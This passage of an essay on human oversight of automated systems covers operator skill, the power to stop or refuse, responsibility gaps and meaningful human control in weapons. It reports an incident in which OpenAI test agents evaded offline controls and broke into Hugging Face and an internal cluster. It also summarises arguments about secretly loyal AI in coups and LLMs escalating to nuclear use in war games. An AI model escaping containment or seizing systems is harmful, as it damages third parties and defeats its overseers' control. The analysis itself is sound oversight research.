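The study doesn't prove that AI caused either the success or the narrowing. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI earlier, and popular topics may have attracted both AI use and citations. Most of the papers also predate today's language models and self-driving laboratories. A reduction of less than 5 percent is modest, but it is evidence against the hope that faster research will automatically explore more.

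### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills can safely lapse. Few engineers need to use a slide rule, and no sailor could aim a gun by hand at a missile that will arrive in seven seconds. The crew's training time is better spent learning to recognise when the automatic system is about to fire at a friendly aircraft.

Bainbridge argued that if a process is cheap and simple to shut down, the machine should shut it down when something goes wrong, and the operator doesn't need the skill to save it. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response will help. Manual skill is most valuable when stopping is dangerous or expensive and a person has time to act, as in an aircraft with faulty instruments. People also need enough skill to recognise a wrong answer, even if they never have to produce the right one themselves.

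People may be able to maintain their skills with little disruption to the work. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If an automatic controller produces 10 percent more than a person would, running by hand for one hour in every 40 would reduce output by about 0.2 percent. A laboratory could have chemists identify one sample in 40 without the software, which would also let it check their skill regularly. Officers in a targeting cell could work through past cases by hand without delaying any current decision.

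Simulators are better for situations too dangerous to practise for real. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Designers can simulate only the faults they have thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. This limit may be why the pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments did no better on unfamiliar failures. A simulator also contains only what its designers know about the plant, so operators still need some time with the real plant to learn the rest.

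## Human pauses, refusals and restraint

An operator who has kept her skills can tell when something is wrong, but that helps only if she has the time and authority to stop. She may stop to check whether the machine is right, using knowledge that isn't in its data. She may also refuse because she thinks the action itself is wrong, even when the machine has made no mistake.

### The false alarm of 1983

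Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun. He decided it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later found that sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

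Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar also showed nothing after several minutes, but it couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon, so this was weak evidence at first.

Some invented numbers show how much the first reason could matter. If the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000, an alarm alone meant about a 9 percent chance of attack. If only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, the chance drops to 0.1 percent:

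P = as / (as + f)

Here *a* is the chance of an attack, *s* is the share of attacks that would look like this one, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm that looks like this. A programmer could have put the same knowledge into the software, but only if she had thought of it beforehand, whereas Petrov could still use anything he knew once the alarm had started.

Petrov removed a serious risk by dismissing the alarm, but nobody can know whether he prevented a war. Accounts differ on whether he then told his superiors about the alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched because of a warning from a single system. But Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought a confirmed warning could have led frightened Soviet leaders to strike first.

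Petrov's superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log. He believed they withheld a reward because it would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system. An organisation can therefore discourage people from pausing even after a pause has worked.

### Stopping the line at Toyota

Toyota gives a similar power to every worker on its assembly lines and encourages them to use it. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which calls a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. The worker can therefore raise a doubt before being sure it justifies stopping the line.

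If a line finishes one car a minute and a faulty tool goes unnoticed for two hours, 120 cars need repairs. Even if repairing a car costs only a tenth as much as losing one, the repairs cost as much as losing 12 cars. A two-minute stop loses two cars, so five stops lose ten. The workers could therefore stop the line four times without finding a fault and still save money if they caught the faulty tool on the fifth.

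The idea came from the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, whose loom business gave rise to Toyota. The looms stopped by themselves when a thread broke. Machines can stop for faults that their designers expected, but workers can also stop for a strange noise or a part that feels wrong.

People must actually be able to use their authority to stop work. Managers at a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, had insisted on keeping the line moving. When Toyota and GM jointly reopened the plant in 1984, they employed many of the same workers and let them stop the line. Quality improved greatly, but Toyota also changed the training, the teams and the management, so the authority to stop the line can't explain all of the improvement.

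### When events leave no gap

A stopped assembly line does no harm while people think, but many other systems don't wait. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when one step triggers the next with little slack between them. Competitive pressure for speed tends to remove whatever slack is left. The harm done before a person stops such a system is roughly

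D = r(t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where *r* is the harm per minute and the three times are how long people take to notice the problem, understand it and stop it. A stop button shortens only the last.

In 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Staff noticed the problem as it happened and tried to fix it, but they didn't understand it. At one point they removed working code from the unaffected servers, which made the losses worse.

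OpenAI had much more time in the summer of 2026. AI agents in its cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for the June alert, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
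|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal software server | An alert led staff to the messages, but they let the test continue |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded the server, then got back online after staff rebuilt it | Staff resumed the tests without understanding the wider problem |
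| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack |

OpenAI did not recognise what had happened until nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, and 55 days after they first reached the internet. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, an average of more than two a minute.

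The attack happened too fast for anyone to stop it halfway through, but its speed doesn't explain why it began. On June 27 people had a warning, two weeks to spare and the power to stop the test, but they didn't know what another team had learned in May. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to connect the two observations.

### Orders that need many people

A person can also refuse an order that she understands. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army carried out the crackdown without him.

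Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit on rulers and commanders. Davidson also discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview that opens with how coups work without AI. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power by force needs many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist.
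2. Some of them may refuse, and the fear of this deters people from trying.
3. AI could eventually do the work of soldiers, officials and planners.
4. A small group could make these systems loyal to itself, openly or secretly, or keep the most capable ones for its own use.
5. The group could then seize power without broad human support, even in an established democracy.

If a coup needs 20 units and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the units, that chance rises to 59 percent. This assumes that each unit decides independently, but officers watch one another, and many will join whichever side they expect to win, so one refusal may lead to many others or to none.

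The third step is the furthest from present conditions, because armies still need people to load, launch and repair their drones. But a plotter may not need to replace everyone if machines can guard a few key buildings and the remaining soldiers stay in their barracks.

Another objection to the fourth step is that developers could build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. If all 20 units ran the same software and it refused 99 percent of the time, it would be a much stronger barrier than 20 doubtful officers. But all 20 refusals would depend on one design, so anyone who secretly changed it could remove them all. Such a system protects the public only if people outside the chain of command can inspect it.

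A commenter on the forum post for *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would be in danger too. They would have to trust AI to take power for them while having few people available to control it, which would make it easier for an AI with its own goals to keep the power.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which nobody has to plot anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

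1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to use the substitute.
4. As they come to depend less on people, strikes, refusals and even votes will lose force.
5. Losses in one area will speed up losses in others, for example when firms that need few workers use their wealth to influence laws.
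6. People could permanently lose control over their future without any AI system suddenly taking over.

The first premise resembles an old argument that rulers of oil states can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need tax revenue from them. Norway is a counterexample, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Pensioners are another, since they do little paid work and still have considerable political power. But pensioners live in states that depend on younger workers and soldiers, so neither case shows what would happen if governments hardly needed anyone.

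*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment could cause unrest, new laws or a financial crisis, any of which might slow the technology. Accidents can also interrupt it, as when OpenAI delayed some of its training runs after the Hugging Face attack. This objection weakens the prediction that the process would run to its end, but it does less to answer the third premise, since each firm can have good reasons to replace its own staff before any backlash arrives.

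The early steps are already visible in some places, such as targeting cells that need far fewer staff. The last step, permanent loss of control, is a forecast and would require AI to replace people much more widely than it does now.

### Laboratory staff as a check

Laboratory workers can also refuse work or report what they have seen. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause in certain gene-splicing experiments until scientists had discussed the risks. The pause was largely observed by researchers, who understood the experiments and could stop without anyone's permission.

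The Soviet biological weapons programme, a less hopeful case, employed tens of thousands of people in violation of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. Secrecy and division of labour meant that many knew only their own part, and most of those who knew more kept working. Western governments learned the programme's true scale after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

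Laboratory staff are probably a weaker check on dangerous experiments than soldiers are on a coup. A dangerous experiment may need only a few people, and growing a microbe for a weapon can look much like growing it for a vaccine. Automation further reduces the number of witnesses. If five workers each have an independent 20 percent chance of recognising a hazard and objecting, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will, but this falls to 20 percent if only one worker remains.

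Software can replace part of this check, and it may do better than people at catching known hazards. Companies that make DNA to order can compare every request, day or night, with lists of dangerous sequences. These lists can't include hazards nobody has thought of, so a remote-controlled laboratory still needs someone who can ask what an unusual experiment is for and refuse to run it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

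Even without refusing an order, a person may use less force than the situation allows. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested whether language models show such restraint. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

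| Share of each model's games that reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| A threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent.

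*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the game itself was biased towards escalation. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, never a milder one. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose the third all-out war deliberately.

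The scoring also encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory and a side could win outright by gaining enough. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people might also have used imaginary nuclear weapons under these rules.

The 95 percent figure also depends on counting whole games. The two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had a one-in-ten chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games would include at least one. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a model recommends nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, though even one nuclear strike would be disastrous in a real crisis.

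In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate similar teams. People and models chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates, but the models were more likely to escalate in the first of two moves. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions also had a "farcical harmony", which is a serious fault if a team is supposed to produce objections. Both models are now several generations old.

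According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), earlier research found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple, non-technical changes greatly reduced escalation in an earlier war game.

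These games are therefore poor evidence of how often an AI system would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. They more clearly show that a system that behaves calmly in one test may not in another, and that an army should test its systems under time pressure. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep launch decisions with people, so the more likely danger is that a tired leader with minutes to decide will be advised by an AI system that never suggests concessions.

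### Machines without fear or revenge

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they lack human emotions. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. It also wouldn't seek revenge for dead friends, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against coded rules and block those that broke them.

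Arkin was right that human soldiers set a low standard. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and Marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserved dignity and respect. In 1968 American troops spent several hours killing hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, at close enough range to see their victims. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them, but most of the killing had already happened.

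Three weeks before Petrov's false alarm, a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. The pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, later said he had been close enough to see its rows of windows and recognise a civilian type of aircraft, but thought it could be on a military mission.

Arkin's case is only about what machines could do in narrow military situations. A governor, the software meant to block unlawful attacks, has to identify civilians and people who are trying to surrender. Identifying them can depend on a gesture or on what happened a minute earlier. The governor also enforces whatever limits its owner sets, including the number of civilian deaths a commander has agreed to accept.

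People sometimes show mercy that no rule requires. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote that he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war would have allowed the shot, so a program that enforced only those laws would have allowed it too.

An army could combine the two kinds of restraint by requiring both the person and the machine to approve an attack, so that either could call it off. The LessWrong critique suggests something similar for nuclear weapons, an AI system that could veto escalation but never start it. The reviewer who stops 40 of 100 wrong recommendations lets 60 through. If a separate check stops half of those, 30 remain. If each check also rejects 5 percent of the good recommendations, the two together block almost 10 percent, which is a small loss when a strike can wait.

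The calculation depends on the two checks making different mistakes. At Minab, a second check that used the same outdated database entry as the staff would also have approved the strike on the school.

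## Who is responsible for a machine's decision

When a strike hits a school, the families will want to know who is to blame. That is harder to answer if a machine made the decision, because the people involved may not have controlled or expected what it did. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine's decision causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

### The argument for a gap

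*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) first considers who is responsible for harm from ordinary products. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns as it works doesn't fit this arrangement, because it can start to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user expected.

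Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Together, the two philosophers' arguments run as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
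2. A machine that chooses its own actions can cause harm that neither its developers nor its users controlled or foresaw.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So for some harms it is unfair to blame anyone.
5. A just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it.
6. So it is wrong to fight with weapons that typically leave nobody to answer.

Sparrow supplied the premises about the machine and war. He argues that punishing a machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. An army would then have to mourn its machines as it mourns its soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending them. The third premise is fairly safe to assume for the drones and targeting software now in use, but the others are more doubtful.

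### Blame for taking a risk

The first premise doesn't specify what a person has to foresee. Suppose a type of robot injures someone about once every 100,000 hours, and a manager runs 50 of them for 8,000 hours a year each. She can expect about four injuries a year, although she can't predict who will get hurt or when. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. But people are often blamed for risks they knowingly took, even if they didn't foresee the particular harm, as when a drunk driver causes a crash.

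Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander who can choose whether to send an autonomous weapon has some control over whether it causes harm, even if she doesn't choose its targets. The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders have no such control, and he rejects that assumption. Wood (2024) adds that in almost all cases somebody is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon.

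Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that sometimes miss, as artillery does. He thinks it becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, and compares such machines to child soldiers, who are old enough to make choices but too young to bear the blame for them. Simpson and Müller reply in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2016) that the adults who arm children are clearly responsible for the killings, because they know what is likely to follow. Letting a learner driver take a car out alone would likewise be negligent.

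A commander who uses a weapon she knows makes mistakes can reasonably be blamed for them. The case against her is weaker if the developer hid poor test results from her, but then the developer is to blame. Blame is hard to assign when both were careful and honest and the machine still did something nobody had thought of.

The second premise, that machines cause harm nobody controlled or foresaw, depends partly on how the machine is designed. Matthias expected useful machines to keep learning on the job, and so to make mistakes there. The controller at the Japanese chemical plant instead learned on a simulator and then worked within fixed limits. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, fit the premise better, but only until late June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

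Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a commander who refuses to use AI may also have "dirty hands" if it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm.

### Accidents without a culprit

Some harms really are nobody's fault, with or without AI. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge that collapses after rainfall so heavy that engineers expect it only once in 300 years. If the bridge is meant to last 100 years, the chance of such rain during its life is 28 percent:

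1 − (299/300)^100 = 0.28

The engineers of a bridge could have made it stronger, but the money might have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be. If everyone has met the required standard, a death from a rare failure may be nobody's fault. A company can still be responsible for such a harm without deserving blame, as a drug company can when its properly tested medicine has a rare side effect.

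Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, whereas Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could meet a strict enough tolerance level to be permissible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, answer that nobody yet knows whether society can set such standards for AI as it does for bridges, so Simpson and Müller assume what they need to prove. The two cases also differ in who bears the risk, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians near a target usually gain nothing from the weapon.

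Groups can be responsible even when no individual did much wrong. Ethicists call the difficulty of finding a culprit in a large organisation the problem of many hands. For example, several people had a chance to correct the outdated entry behind the Minab strike. An organisation can pay compensation and change its procedures, but it can't go to prison, and its leaders may treat a fine as a business expense.

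### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers at least four things, and that AI can weaken each separately. Culpability means deserving blame. Moral accountability means being able to explain one's actions to other people, as a doctor should be able to explain a diagnosis. Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to citizens. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm.

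Suppose an officer with a few seconds to assess each vehicle approves a strike on the software's top recommendation, and the vehicle turns out to be a bus full of civilians. The strike is unlawful because nobody took feasible steps to check what the vehicle was. Or suppose a factory's packing robot, which adjusts its own movements to save time, breaks a technician's arm. Or suppose an automated laboratory reports a new battery material that is really a known compound, and another team wastes a year on it.

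| Possible gap | Strike | Robot injury | False finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | The officer couldn't check the score in time | Nobody expected the new movement | The chemist used software that had passed its tests |
| Moral accountability | She can't explain why the bus ranked first | The engineers can't explain why the arm swung wider | She can't explain how the software identified the compound |
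| Public accountability | The army keeps the software secret | A safety inspector can't get the robot's records | A public funder can't see the raw data |
| Active responsibility | Staff assume that the software catches old data | The developers treat safety as the factory's job | The team expects reviewers to find any errors |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Software that explains its scores would help the officer justify her decision to a colleague, but the public would learn nothing if the army kept the explanation secret. Compensation would help the technician but might not persuade the developers that safety is their job. Active responsibility deserves the most attention because it is the only one of the four that people can exercise before anyone gets hurt.

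### When blame lands on the operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame for a machine's decision can fall on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and the organisation behind it.

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Early headlines blamed human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the filter whose blockage started the accident, but they had kept the reactor running.

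Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so an accident caused by a bad handover looks like the pilot's failure alone.

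In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court as finding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Each was fined 225,000 euros, the legal maximum, which is less than 1,000 euros for each person who died. Both companies said they would appeal. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty verdict* (2026), Airbus had known of problems with the type of sensor involved since at least 2002. The official investigation had listed pilot error among several causes, so the court's wording may overstate the companies' responsibility. Still, the case shows that a court can look beyond the pilots when it assigns responsibility, even if it takes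 17 years.

An operator can also deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking down. Uber had disabled the built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She had failed at her job, but Uber had assigned her to watch for rare faults in a system that usually works, which people do badly.

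Misplaced blame can also make the next accident more likely. Suppose a company could spend $100,000 to repair a fault that has a 10 percent chance of causing a $2 million accident. If the company would pay the whole cost of the accident, its expected loss is $200,000, so the repair is worthwhile. If the operator and her insurer would pay 80 percent, the company's expected loss drops to $40,000, and it saves money by leaving the fault alone.

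Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Early headlines are therefore a poor basis for judging who is responsible, particularly while the machine's records are secret.

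### Who could be liable now

The officer is the person most likely to be blamed for the strike on the bus, because the records show that she approved it. But suppose her commander knew that about 10 percent of the software's recommendations were wrong and ordered 100 strikes with almost no time for review. The chance that all 100 targets were correct would be about 1 in 38,000. The commander would deserve more of the blame than the officer, having knowingly taken that risk and set the pace.

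A criminal court may be unable to convict either the officer or the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a person under her command did. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and the officer probably didn't intend to kill civilians. The commander could be guilty of her own crime for ordering the attacks, but the same requirement would usually apply. Courts have sometimes accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, but lawyers dispute when it is enough.

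Assigning responsibility was difficult even before AI. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that they hadn't known the building was a hospital. The state can still owe compensation when no individual is guilty, though victims often have no practical way to claim it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed draft wording under which accountability cannot pass to machines, but courts would still have to decide which person is accountable.

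The technician with the broken arm is in a better position. An accident report might blame her for reaching in before cutting the robot's power, even if her manager counted every minute the line was stopped. But the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect if she shows that one is likely.

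The directive's preamble also says that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. For compensation, this closes much of Matthias's gap, because liability no longer depends on blame. Foresight can still matter, since in many countries a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was insufficient to discover the defect. The older rules, which were less clear about whether software counts as a product, still apply to robots already on the market, and factories may use those robots for another decade or more. A claim against the technician's employer would depend on national law.

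The team that wasted a year on the false material probably can't use the directive, because it covers injuries and certain kinds of damage, not lost research time. In science, responsibility depends more on authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, do not allow AI systems to be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. The human authors are responsible for the whole paper, including any part a machine produced.

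This rule ensures that somebody is held responsible, but that person may not have been able to check the work. A student who looked after the robots overnight could take the blame for an identification that her supervisor had left to software. It would be fairer to blame the supervisor, who chose that arrangement. The team can at least correct or retract a false paper, as A-Lab's team partly did, and other laboratories can retest the claim.

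### The dignity objection

Some critics think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if the machine is accurate and somebody answers for the death. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that a machine treats its victim as a mere target and has no humanity to which the victim can appeal.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that respect for an enemy requires somebody to accept responsibility for killing him, and that the dead man's family deserve to know who decided to kill him and why. He returned to the subject of respect in *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016). According to a reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), he claims that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy soldiers, or even express disrespect, in a way that accepted weapons don't. The reply calls this difference illusory. An artillery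 crew may never see the people they kill, and killing with a shell expresses no more respect than killing with a drone.

Sparrow could answer that the crew at least chose where to fire. He already condemns anti-personnel mines partly because nobody decides who will step on them. But the commander of an autonomous weapon also chooses where to send it and what it may attack, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

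Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make another version of the objection, arguing that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's responsibility gap, and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Human soldiers also kill for bad reasons, including revenge, and the laws of war can permit an attack whatever the soldier feels about the enemy.

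The dignity objection matters most if autonomous weapons turn out to be more accurate than weapons guided by people. Suppose an attack would kill ten bystanders if a person guided the weapon and five if a machine did. Someone who insists on a human decision has to accept five more deaths for the sake of dignity, which is difficult to defend to those five people. But nobody has shown that armies face such a choice, because the accuracy of autonomous weapons in battle is largely unknown.

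Human approval doesn't necessarily satisfy the objection either. If dignity requires somebody to consider a person's life before ending it, the 20-second checks reported from Gaza aren't enough.

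## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control means that people have enough influence over a system for its actions to follow human reasons and for people to be held responsible for those actions. The exact conditions have been disputed since a campaign group criticized British policy on drones.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less clear. A 2011 note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and as legal if the aircraft's software could apply the laws of war.

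Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, pointed out in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that the promise of "human control" ruled out almost nothing, because even the most autonomous weapon works within some limits set by a person. The group asked instead for *meaningful* control over each individual attack. The people planning an attack need enough information about the area, the weapon's effects and why each target was suggested. Somebody must take a positive action to start the attack, and those involved must be accountable for the result. One attack may hit several objects, but a weapon is no longer under meaningful control if it goes on to make further attacks that each need separate thought.

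Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the signal. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates this with a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. A human fires the weapon but knows nothing about the target.

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire without a button press for each target. In their view, people control these weapons meaningfully if three conditions hold:

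1. The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard that a campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed in 2014. It would require commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. They object that no catapult crew could have met it. This is a good objection to using the standard for all weapons, but there is more reason to require a way to call off an autonomous weapon, because it can choose a new target in flight and a catapult's stone can't.

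*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) lists four elements of such control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. It applies these to the design of a weapon and the training of its users, to its use in an attack, and to any investigation afterwards.

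Roff and Moyes are stricter than Horowitz and Scharre about who decides. They hold that a general who approves a campaign doesn't control the attacks in it. Somebody close to the fighting must judge each attack, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. However, the law doesn't define how large a single attack can be, so an army could call a week of strikes across a province one attack and cover them all with a single approval. Roff and Moyes want a requirement of human control partly to stop armies from stretching the word "attack" this way.

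### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the best-known philosophical account. They start from a theory by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. According to this theory, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Somebody under the influence of a powerful drug may not respond to reasons at all, while somebody who has been brainwashed responds to another person's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for control:

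1. **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate the person from the effect.
2. **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that other people may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

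Tracking depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different, so a good record is not enough. Suppose a commander doesn't want to strike a building if children are inside. The system must detect children when they are there, must not report them when they aren't, and must hold fire when it detects them.

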